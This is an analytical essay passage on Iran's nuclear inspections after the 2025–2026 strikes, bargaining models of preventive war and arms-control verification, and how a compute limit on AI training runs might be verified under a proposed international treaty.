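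Danger to inspectors might excuse Iran from taking them into a damaged tunnel, but it doesn't explain why Iran has not sent the agency a written account of its uranium. In February 2026, ten days before the second war, the agency offered to examine the design papers for the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran instead of at the site. Iran did not accept. By November the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, and it was "increasingly concerned", according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has a serious reason not to send an honest account, which would tell the attackers where to look, but that doesn't make it impossible to send one.

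In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four governments also point out that the Board gave Iran more than a year to change course before reporting it to the Security Council, and that the delay achieved nothing. That is true, but the year included renewed UN sanctions and a second war, so it was a poor test of whether patience works.

In November Grossi tried to get round the deadlock by encouraging Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that could lead to the inspectors' return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran had accepted something like this in the autumn of 2025, when it reopened its undamaged sites a few at a time. Such an arrangement seems further off now. On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency had no inspectors in the country and that the supreme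 leader had not authorised talks, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). He expected Iranian experts to rebuild the damaged plants.

### How long a delay?

Trump has repeatedly said that the 2025 strikes effectively obliterated Iran's programme, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' USD 20 million reward for nuclear info* (2026). In the weeks after the strikes, officials gave widely different estimates of how long the damage would delay the programme.

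The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency gave the shortest estimate. Its preliminary assessment, which leaked on 24 June 2025, put the delay at a few months. Press accounts said the analysts had low confidence in it. The analysts assumed that much of the underground equipment had survived and that Iran had moved uranium out before the strikes.

Grossi said a few days later that Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months. He assumed that Iran still had the necessary skills and industry, which is hard to dispute. His estimate was for restarting a few cascades, not for finishing a bomb.

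A Pentagon spokesman estimated in July 2025 that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by one to two years, "probably closer to two". He cited internal intelligence assessments but did not publish the reasoning. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and told members of Congress that the loss of the metal-making plant was a particular obstacle. Ratcliffe's estimate assumes that Iran has nowhere else to make uranium metal and would need to replace what it lost, but a much smaller workshop might be enough for a few weapons.

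Israel's Atomic Energy Commission gave the longest estimate, "many years", and said the effect could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material. How long the effect lasts depends almost entirely on that condition. Making bomb material from uranium already enriched to 60% takes only about 2% of the enrichment work needed to make it from natural uranium. If Iran can reach its stock of 60% uranium, it could make do with a small fraction of the centrifuges it had before. Otherwise, it must rebuild its plants on something like the old scale.

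By December 2026 the periods given in the shortest estimates had passed, and Iran was not publicly known to have enriched any more uranium. The estimates could still have been right, because they described what Iran could do if it tried, and the agency cannot verify whether it has tried. The second war and the American blockade would also have slowed any rebuilding, so even a full inspection might not show how much delay the 2025 strikes caused on their own.

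### Measured and unmeasured risk

Critics say the strikes replaced a risk that inspectors could measure with one that nobody can. Defenders reply that the measured risk was growing fast, and the agency's figures support this. In the 27 days before the war, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew by 32.3 kg, which contained about 19 kg of uranium-235, or three-quarters of a significant quantity. At that rate Iran would have added enough for about 15 more bombs by November 2026. It might not have kept up the pace, because its stock of 20% uranium fell by 90 kg in the same weeks, but it had just announced that it would make more 20% uranium too.

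Watching a stockpile grow does not stop it growing. What inspectors gave other governments was warning. Let T be the time that Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to, and D the time before outsiders found out. They would then have

warning time = T − D

in which to respond. By destroying plants, the strikes made T longer. They also made D longer, because inspectors no longer visit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that T was 8 months before the war and inspectors would have noticed after one, which left 7 months. If T is now 20 months and foreign intelligence would notice after 6, the strikes doubled the warning to 14 months. If intelligence would take 18 months, they cut it to 2.

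The case for the strikes therefore depends heavily on intelligence. Israeli agencies clearly knew a great deal about Iran in 2025, since they could find so many of the scientists. But knowing where scientists live doesn't mean knowing how much uranium is in a tunnel, and American and Israeli agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's enrichment work after Osirak. The $20 million reward suggests that the US military thinks there is still a lot it doesn't know. The reward also casts some doubt on the claim that the programme is gone.

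The critics are right about the uranium. Their case is weaker on centrifuges and undeclared sites, because when the attacks began inspectors had already been unable to follow centrifuge production for four years, and the agency had been asking about undeclared sites without success since 2019. It is also uncertain whether the attacks made Iran's leaders more determined to have a bomb. They have good reason to want a deterrent after two wars, but in November 2026 Iran was still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still said it would return to full safeguards.

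If inspectors do return, they may not be able to account for all the uranium. At 60% enrichment, one significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium, less than a tenth of the stock. If they dug out and measured 390 kg, the missing 51 kg might have leaked from broken containers or lie under rock that nobody can safely move, or Iran might have taken it away. Iraq spent years unable to account for a few bombs that it had probably destroyed, and Iran could likewise be unable to account for enough uranium for a nuclear weapon.

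## When a threat supports an inspection agreement and when it undoes one

Saddam Hussein let inspectors into his palaces in 2002 under threat of invasion, but the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants in 2025 drove inspectors out. Political scientists have modeled such cases and counted past attacks. Whether a threat helps or hurts inspections seems to depend largely on what a government expects to happen if it complies.

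### Four premises

Anyone who wants to back inspections with force has to assume four things.

1. Inspectors or intelligence agencies detect a violation in time for others to act. Iraq strains this premise most, because it was enriching uranium in secret before 1991 while inspectors visited its declared sites every year.
2. Detection leads to punishment. The hardest case is North Korea, whose false plutonium declaration inspectors exposed in 1992, but which the United States did not bomb because a war might have devastated Seoul.
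3. The punishment costs the state more than the violation gains it. Iran lost more than half its oil exports in 2012 and 2013 and more than doubled its centrifuges.
4. A state that complies is safe. Iraq had no banned stockpiles left and was admitting inspectors when the United States invaded in 2003.

Better intelligence and more bombers strengthen the first three premises but not the fourth. They may weaken the fourth, because they also make it easier to attack a country that has complied.

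### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a bomb is worth 10 to a government and that an attack would cost it 20. If it cheats, inspectors detect this with probability 0.6, and other states then attack with probability 0.8. A cheater therefore faces a 48% chance of an attack (0.6 × 0.8), which would also destroy its chance of a bomb. Cheating is worth

0.52 × 10 − 0.48 × 20 = −4.4

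Complying brings trade and aid worth 2. But other states may attack anyway, because they don't believe the inspectors or want a different government in power. If r is the chance of that, complying is worth

2 − 20r

Complying is better than cheating only while r is below 0.32. Cheating is worth −4.4, while complying is worth 0 at r = 0.1 and −8 at r = 0.5. At r = 0.5 the government therefore does better to cheat, even though the threat against cheaters has not changed.

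Making the threat harsher has a limited effect. Doubling the harm from an attack from 20 to 40 would raise the limit on r only from 0.32 to 0.40. Raising the reward for complying from 2 to 4 instead would do slightly more, lifting the limit to 0.42. No punishment, however severe, can raise the limit to 0.48, because at that point the state runs the same risk of attack whether it cheats or complies.

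Poor detection can undo the agreement even if assurance is perfect. If inspectors detected cheating only 30% of the time, cheating would be worth 2.8, more than the 2 that a completely safe state gets for complying.

Leaders have to guess r from what the threatening governments have said and done, including to other countries.

### Why promises are hard to believe

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave several reasons why governments can fail to reach one. One is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a promise that one of them will later have good reason to break.

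Suppose, again with invented numbers, that states A and B divide an income of 100 a year. A would win a war with probability 70%, and war would cost each side 10 a year, so A can expect 60 a year from fighting and B can expect 20. Any division that gives A between 60 and 80 suits both better than war. Now suppose that B will have a bomb in a year, and that A's chance of winning will then fall to 30%. From then on B will settle only for a division that gives A between 20 and 40. Even if B hands over everything in the first year, the most A can get over ten years is

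100 + 9 × 40 = 460

against 600 from fighting now. A permanent division of 65 to 35 would beat war for both, but B can't bind itself to accept 35 once it is strong enough to demand more. A therefore attacks. In Fearon's words, quoted by Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, the declining state does so because "it fears the peace it will have to accept".

Robert Powell also considered the cost of arming. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) summarises his 1993 work as showing that the cost of arms and the shift in power that follows can together explain why states arm or fight to stop a rival from arming. A long arms race may cost so much that a short war seems less expensive.

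Bas and Coe find that war is more likely when a state expects the shift in power to be large, probable and lasting. Because these are expectations, a state may attack to prevent a shift that would never have happened, or fail to prevent one that does. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. The United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. Bas and Coe suggest that the United States held back partly because it expected the Soviet programme to take much longer.

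Inspection can solve B's half of the problem, because B only has to promise not to build a bomb, which outsiders can check, rather than promise restraint after it has one. But B now needs A to promise not to attack once B has given up its programme. A will still have its bombers, and nobody inspects whether it intends to keep that promise.

### Uncertainty, and when to strike or bargain

Debs and Monteiro (2014) conclude in *Known Unknowns* that peace prevails if a rival can see perfectly whether a state is arming, because the threat of preventive war then deters the state from arming. If the rival might miss the effort, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

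On this view, an innocent state can be in danger simply because others cannot tell that it is innocent. Debs and Monteiro think uncertainty about Iraq's weapons was enough to make the invasion of Iraq a rational choice, though many people attribute it to misperception or other irrational behaviour. William Spaniel, who also studies bargaining and war, objected in a Duck of Minerva post that Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting. If imperfect information had been the main cause of the war, that was the time to gather more information. Spaniel's objection seems right about the last months, when inspectors were reducing the uncertainty every week and the United States invaded anyway.

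*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models when a state will attack another's nuclear programme. One state works on a bomb while another watches imperfectly. Without a deal, the watcher waits until the bomb seems close and then attacks. Both the programme's advances and the watcher's detection of them are random, so the first state may get a bomb by surprise, or the watcher may start a war by mistake. The paper also finds that delaying a programme or watching it better may encourage a state to pursue a bomb. The likely reason is that a confident watcher is willing to wait longer, which gives the state more time to try.

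Israel's raids on unfinished reactors in Iraq and Syria fit this model badly, because both countries were years from a bomb. One could argue that Israel was about to lose its last easy chance to strike, but if "close" can mean "about to become harder to bomb", the prediction rules out much less.

Bas and Coe found in 2018 that the two sides can strike a deal only if the alternative is costly conflict. A deal is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems nearly finished, and less likely in between. An early deal rests on the threat of sanctions, and a late one on the threat of immediate conflict. In between, the state watching the programme would presumably rather wait than fight, so it cannot offer to forgo conflict in exchange for a deal.

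A late deal must also be more generous. A government that expects a generous offer later will refuse a modest one now and carry on with its programme. The 1994 deal with North Korea and the 2015 deal with Iran both fit this theory, since each came late and included large concessions. But Bas and Coe knew about both cases when they built the theory, so the fit is only weak support for it.

Spaniel (2019) is more optimistic about securing restraint early through concessions. In that model, a state does not build if the threat of preventive war is credible or if a bomb would cost too much. Otherwise, its rival immediately offers concessions in proportion to the value of the programme, and the state accepts. The rival keeps making them because the state could go back to building if they stopped. The models differ on whether a state gains by holding out, and the answer probably depends on whether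 its leaders expect their bargaining position to improve as the programme advances.

### Enough to verify, enough to attack

Inspections can reduce the uncertainty that can lead to war, but Coe and Vaynman explain why a state with nothing to hide may still refuse them. Inspectors who check that a military base holds no banned weapons also learn how the base is laid out and what else is there. A deal therefore has to let inspectors see enough to verify compliance without exposing too much about the state's military, and meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet.

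The first is transparency, meaning that inspection must be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out a factor that discounts future payoffs, the condition is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the deal can offer as a reward for complying. G is what the state gains from the weapon, compared with its position if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. A cheater loses it if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon soon becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the other side notices.

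With the illustrative values S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the other side must notice at least 44% of failed attempts if λ is 0.1, and at least 76% if the state has better engineers and λ is 0.15. Skilled states therefore need closer inspection. A limit of a hundred weapons needs less inspection than a limit of zero, because a few weapons above a hundred would change the balance of power much less than the first few would.

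The second requirement, security, is that inspection must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack than keep the deal. Suppose inspection reaches that point at τ = 0.6. The first state could then accept any level of inspection between 0.44 and 0.6. No level works for the second state, because any level high enough to reassure its rival would also tempt the rival to attack.

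Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other side could respond. Perfect inspection would leave both sides in the same military position as having no deal, and would save them the cost of arming. Inspection can make up for distrust, but it is harder to make up for the information that inspection reveals. Distrust alone therefore can't explain why arms control is rare.

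The paper tests this on three periods of history. Between the world wars, for example, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could hardly miss a battleship under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared that if France learned of this, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

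A change in inspection method can ease the problem, as it did in the negotiations for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" but later concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides then settled on narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides judged the inspections good enough.

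Soviet leaders had also decided that their military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. This complicates the theory, because a government that complains about espionage may have a less respectable motive, and outsiders will find it hard to tell. Iraq's complaints were better founded, since American intelligence had used the inspectorate to spy.

Coe and Vaynman argue that sufficiently intrusive inspections could have satisfied the United States about Iraq, if Saddam had dared to accept them. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group established the truth at modest cost. But the group operated under an American occupation, after the government had fallen and could no longer intimidate witnesses. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what inspectors could have found with Saddam still in charge, and the United States might not have believed them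 anyway.

Coe and Vaynman also use the trade-off to explain the 2015 Iran deal, which provided close monitoring of enrichment plants but much less at military bases. Plants that produce fissile material are large and few, and their work is hard to disguise, so inspectors can check them without seeing many other secrets. Weapons design work is small in scale and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing, so checking it means entering military bases. Coe and Vaynman judged that monitoring the plants posed little risk to Iran. Ten years after the deal, attackers bombed those plants. The bombing shows that a state may face serious danger at an inspected site even if the inspectors give nothing away. It does not show that the inspections helped the attackers, since the plants' locations had been public for years.

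An independent inspectorate can help if it tells the other side only whether the inspected state is complying. Both sides must trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. Better satellites can also replace some inspections, as they did in the arms talks of the early 1970s. A third possibility, which Coe and Vaynman mention only in a footnote, is to ban more than the weapon itself. A ban on all motor vehicles between the world wars would have been easy to check, because nobody would have had to tell an army lorry from a civilian one, but no country would have accepted the economic damage.

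### Counting the attacks

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) assembled the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They found this was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state with the programme was highly autocratic, or when the two had opposed foreign policies. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation made no clear difference.

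Governments have considered many attacks on nuclear plants that they never carried out. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear plants. The options included using tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African plant. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute.

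These cases are hard to reconcile with the finding that retaliation and condemnation don't deter. Fuhrmann writes that the United States did not attack China or North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and that Indian officials feared condemnation. One explanation is that the data set counts attacks that were seriously considered as well as those carried out. A government that plans an attack and then abandons it for fear of the consequences is therefore recorded as a case of targeting.

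The study reports a coefficient of 2.845 for earlier violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, reports that other researchers obtained the same figures from the original data and code. Their check rules out a slip in the calculation but added no cases.

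*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) judged an attack on Iran less likely than the press suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. The paper counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, both by Israel on countries it had fought before. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plants the next year. The forecast was wrong, but the attack fit the earlier pattern fairly well because it followed direct fighting between the two countries.

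The same two political scientists also studied whether attacks work, using 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. Peacetime raids caused modest delays. Wartime raids were less effective because bombers missed or the attackers didn't know where the important plants were. In 1991, some Iraqi plants escaped because the United States didn't know they existed. The attacks that did cause delay came when the target was still far from having a bomb, which is also when international law gives the attacker the least justification.

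The sixteen attacks hit the programmes of only four countries (Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria), and several were repeat attacks on the same plant, such as the heavy water works in Norway or the unfinished power station at Bushehr, so they provide less evidence than sixteen independent cases would. One of the two peacetime raids was followed by a much larger weapons programme, and the other by none. If both raids had the same chance of ending a programme, one success in two would be consistent with a chance anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Attackers also choose their targets, so the programmes they bomb may differ from those they leave alone.

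Pooling the cases may be a mistake. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, warns that bombing a research reactor could have quite different consequences from bombing a state that is mastering the whole process of making nuclear fuel. Iran was such a state in 2025, and hardly any of the earlier peacetime raids had targeted one.

These figures don't measure the effect on governments that were only watching. After the American strikes of June 2025, the strategist Matthew Kroenig argued that other leaders must now expect an illegal weapons programme to bring "a devastating confrontation with the Pentagon". An opinion article in The Hill, *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem*, disputes this. *What's Making Some Countries Daydream About Nukes Again?* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that the attack might cause what it was meant to prevent,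 and adds that most of the countries that might want a bomb are American allies and partners.

In the terms of the worked example, Kroenig expects the strikes to raise the perceived risk of cheating. They may also have raised r. A leader who thinks Iran was bombed for breaking its obligations has a reason to comply, but one who thinks inspection gave Iran no protection has much less reason to do so.

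## How a training run compares with an enrichment plant as a thing to inspect

A state gains nothing by complying unless others can see that it has complied. The data centres where companies train AI models are large, like Iran's enrichment plants, and their hardware is easier to count than uranium. But data centres do many kinds of work, and a state that already has a large one could break a compute limit within days.

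One of the most detailed proposals for such a limit is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that AI much more capable than people at every mental task could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility open to inspection.

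These limits are strict. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times that amount.

### Hardware that inspectors can count

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to print them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips use. By contrast, eleven states run enrichment plants, and Iraq bought centrifuge technology from West Germany. A secret factory for frontier chips is therefore much less plausible than a secret hall of centrifuges. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that nobody could build such a factory today.

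Taiwan could not easily join a treaty that China helps run. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an agreement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Chips are also easier to account for than nuclear material. Inspectors at a reprocessing plant must allow for measurement errors and for plutonium stuck in the pipes, whereas chip inspectors can check whether each chip is in its rack. Under the draft, each state would list its chips by type, number and, where possible, serial number, and update the list every 90 days. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

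Compiling the first list of chips would be the hard part. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that put the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but the large facilities it has catalogued hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for after further work. These figures come from public sources, and governments could do better by demanding sales records.

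A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods would find most sites of that size if nobody had tried to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to find. They acknowledge that the figure is based on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do more.

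Inspectors of AI training could not use some of the IAEA's best tools. Chips are not radioactive (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), so radiation detectors at a border would not find them. Wiping a cabinet with a cloth, which can show that someone handled uranium there years ago, would not show what a computer was doing last month.

### Ordinary work on the same machines

Power reactors rarely need uranium enriched above 5%, so a stock enriched to 60% is suspicious in itself. Inspectors can't judge AI chips this way, because the same cluster can run a public chatbot one week and train a forbidden model the next, with no change that a visitor could see. They therefore have to count the chips and then find out what the chips are doing.

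Under the draft, inspectors could do this by measuring a cluster's power use and network traffic, repeating some of the declared computations to see whether the results match, or limiting how fast chips exchange data. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a cluster with slow connections could serve users but not train efficiently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this approach as especially promising because it would need only minor changes to existing technology. If no method gives enough assurance, the draft would require the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to check that they stay off.

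These checks would also expose unrelated secrets. An enrichment plant holds few of them, but a data centre may be working for an intelligence agency, a military and several competing companies at once. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that even summary records could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a state can mobilise its computers. Software that is better at spotting forbidden runs would also be better at inferring other secrets from the same data. The draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks there. This is probably unavoidable, but it would give a government planning a secret run good reason to classify the site as sensitive.

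Inspectors could in principle find and weigh all of Iran's enriched uranium, but a training run produces a file. Once somebody has copied it, seizing the original or destroying the data centre achieves little, and no inspector can certify that there are no more copies. Inspectors provide "information, not a warning", as Daley puts it, if they discover a run only after the model has been copied.

Existing models are also a problem, because a developer can improve one with far less computation than it took to train. They resemble a stock of partly enriched uranium, for which most of the enrichment work is already done. The draft would therefore limit additional training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new ones. It would not try to recall models that anyone can already download.

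### Breakout in hours or days

How quickly a state could break the limit depends on the number of its chips and the speed of each. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses 8-bit numbers, which H100s process quickly, and that each chip achieves half its maximum speed, or about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixteen chips would then reach the threshold for supervision in

10²² ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

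and the ban at 10²⁴ in two years. This is one reason for the choice of 16. The owner of a cluster just small enough to escape registration could do a modest run in a week but would find a banned one impractical.

For the large clusters that inspectors would be watching, the same arithmetic is much less comforting.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
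| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

Real runs would take longer, particularly the shortest ones, because training steps cannot all happen at once. With 16-bit numbers and chips working at 40% of their maximum speed, each duration in the table would be about two and a half times as long. But even if 10²⁶ FLOP took a month, that would be far shorter than the one-year breakout time that American negotiators sought for Iran.

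A state can exceed the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP without having a dangerous model, just as Iran exceeded the 3.67% enrichment limit in the 2015 deal while still a long way from a bomb. Inspectors could work out how far Iran had to go because physicists know roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needs. Nobody knows how much computation would produce an AI that threatens everyone. Scher and colleagues admit this, and chose a low threshold partly for that reason. A state that passed 10²⁴ FLOP in an afternoon might be years from anything catastrophic or quite close to it, and other governments would have to respond without knowing which.

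Nuclear procedures would be far too slow to stop a forbidden training run. The 2015 Iran deal allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspect site, long enough for 100,000 chips to complete two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Restoring UN sanctions took 30 days. Suppose inspectors reported a 12-day run within a day of its start and governments agreed on a response within another week, which would be extraordinarily quick. Governments would then have only four days to stop the run, which is too little time for trade sanctions to work.

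Inspectors would therefore have to be on site at all times and able to stop a run immediately. The draft provides for continuous monitoring, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that someone could cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. This should work against a company but is less reliable against a government, which can order the inspectors out. North Korea took almost four years to test a bomb after expelling inspectors, so other states had plenty of time to act. After an expulsion from a large data centre, they might have less than two weeks. The draft also gives the United States and China joint control of its Executive Council, which approves surprise inspections and acts only by consensus.

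Some people would lengthen the breakout time by limiting chips, much as the Iran deal limited centrifuges and uranium. On the draft's assumptions, a state could keep only about 3,200 H100s if reaching 10²⁶ FLOP had to take it a full year, and only 32 if the threshold were 10²⁴. The world has some 20 million AI chips, so matching the nuclear standard of a one-year breakout time would mean giving up almost all of them.

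Scher and colleagues considered having governments dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A state might then need a decade or more to rebuild, and the work would be hard to miss. They decided that the longer warning was not clearly worth losing the useful work that existing models do. Their draft lets chips remain under supervision but allows the Executive Council to cap yearly production, so no state can build up a large surplus and then withdraw.

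Other proposals set a higher limit on training compute and also limit processing speed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, two plans from 2025, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, would both ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The first would also cap processing speed at 10¹⁹ operations a second and the second at 10²⁰. If the cap covered all the chips in a run, the run would take just over three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP under the first plan and nearly four months under the second. Inspectors would have more time than under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with no cap on large clusters, but developers could lawfully train much larger models.

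### The same capability from fewer chips

The amount of uranium-235 in a bomb does not fall much from year to year. The amount of computation behind a given AI capability does. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls threefold a year as researchers find better algorithms. If a capability takes C₀ today, then after t years it takes

C₀ ÷ 3ᵗ

A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take 10²² FLOP a little over four years from now. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without asking permission.

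The threefold figure is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, which would put that date between two and a half and almost seven years away. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same capability with different amounts of computation. Its estimates of the yearly reduction range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, though the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

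Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress is slower for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with experiments on very small models. At about 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may have been only twentyfold. If small runs generally benefit less, a limit that kept everyone to small runs would lose its effect more slowly. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is a millionth of the draft's threshold for supervision, so the result may not hold at the sizes that matter for a treaty.

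Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, which equals roughly two years of progress at the average rate. Another invention like that could make a treaty's thresholds obsolete before inspectors heard of it. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council has to agree to the change.

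For the same reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research on more efficient training and on better AI chips. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. An algorithm leaves even less physical evidence than work on the design of a bomb, but they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could watch and interview many of them. The IAEA's powers are much weaker, since its inspectors cannot question unwilling scientists. Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify the restrictions in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and says that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

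### What inspectors could do now

Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. The table gives examples from each level of readiness.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Visits to data centres, cloud companies' records, power monitoring |
| Needs engineering work | Software that checks a chip's rough location, a register of advanced chips |
| Needs research | Counters in the chip that record its operations, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, built-in off-switches |
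| Speculative | Training runs that cannot start until several governments approve them electronically |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. Changes to the chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, and Ansari estimates that the whole process would take six to eight years or more. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall more than 700-fold in six years.

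But Ansari also counts physical inspection among the core methods for a treaty, and inspectors could start that immediately. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, arguing that better access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can walk into a data centre, count its chips and install cameras have less need for self-reporting chips. Most of the other methods Scher and Thiergart reviewed would take years to develop.

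*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence) and could provide some assurance fairly soon. The other three rely on features of the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. According to the paper, a determined state could probably defeat these three until there has been substantial further research. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP at the draft's rate, so the paper's conclusions do not cover runs near the draft's limit.

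*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a whole cluster and the outside world, instead of individual chips or servers. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the cluster was used, but they would need other methods to tell whether that use was allowed.

For the next few years, a compute limit would need many inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, not all of them for AI. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, so the number of large sites is not unmanageable, although most nuclear facilities get occasional visits instead of a permanent team. The US nuclear safety regulator does use permanent teams, with two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Smaller sites would be harder to cover,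 because the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres with enough power for about 100 H100s, and the draft would require registration of AI clusters well below that size.

Governments would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, a question they cannot settle by research. Daley recalls that in 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests and the Soviet Union offered three, though neither number came from seismologists. The two governments eventually agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspections.

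### Does the nuclear model mislead?

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the comparison fails in three ways. AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear technology has few uses. AI has no ingredient that suppliers can withhold, as they can with plutonium or enriched uranium. The value of AI rises gradually with its quality, while even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position.

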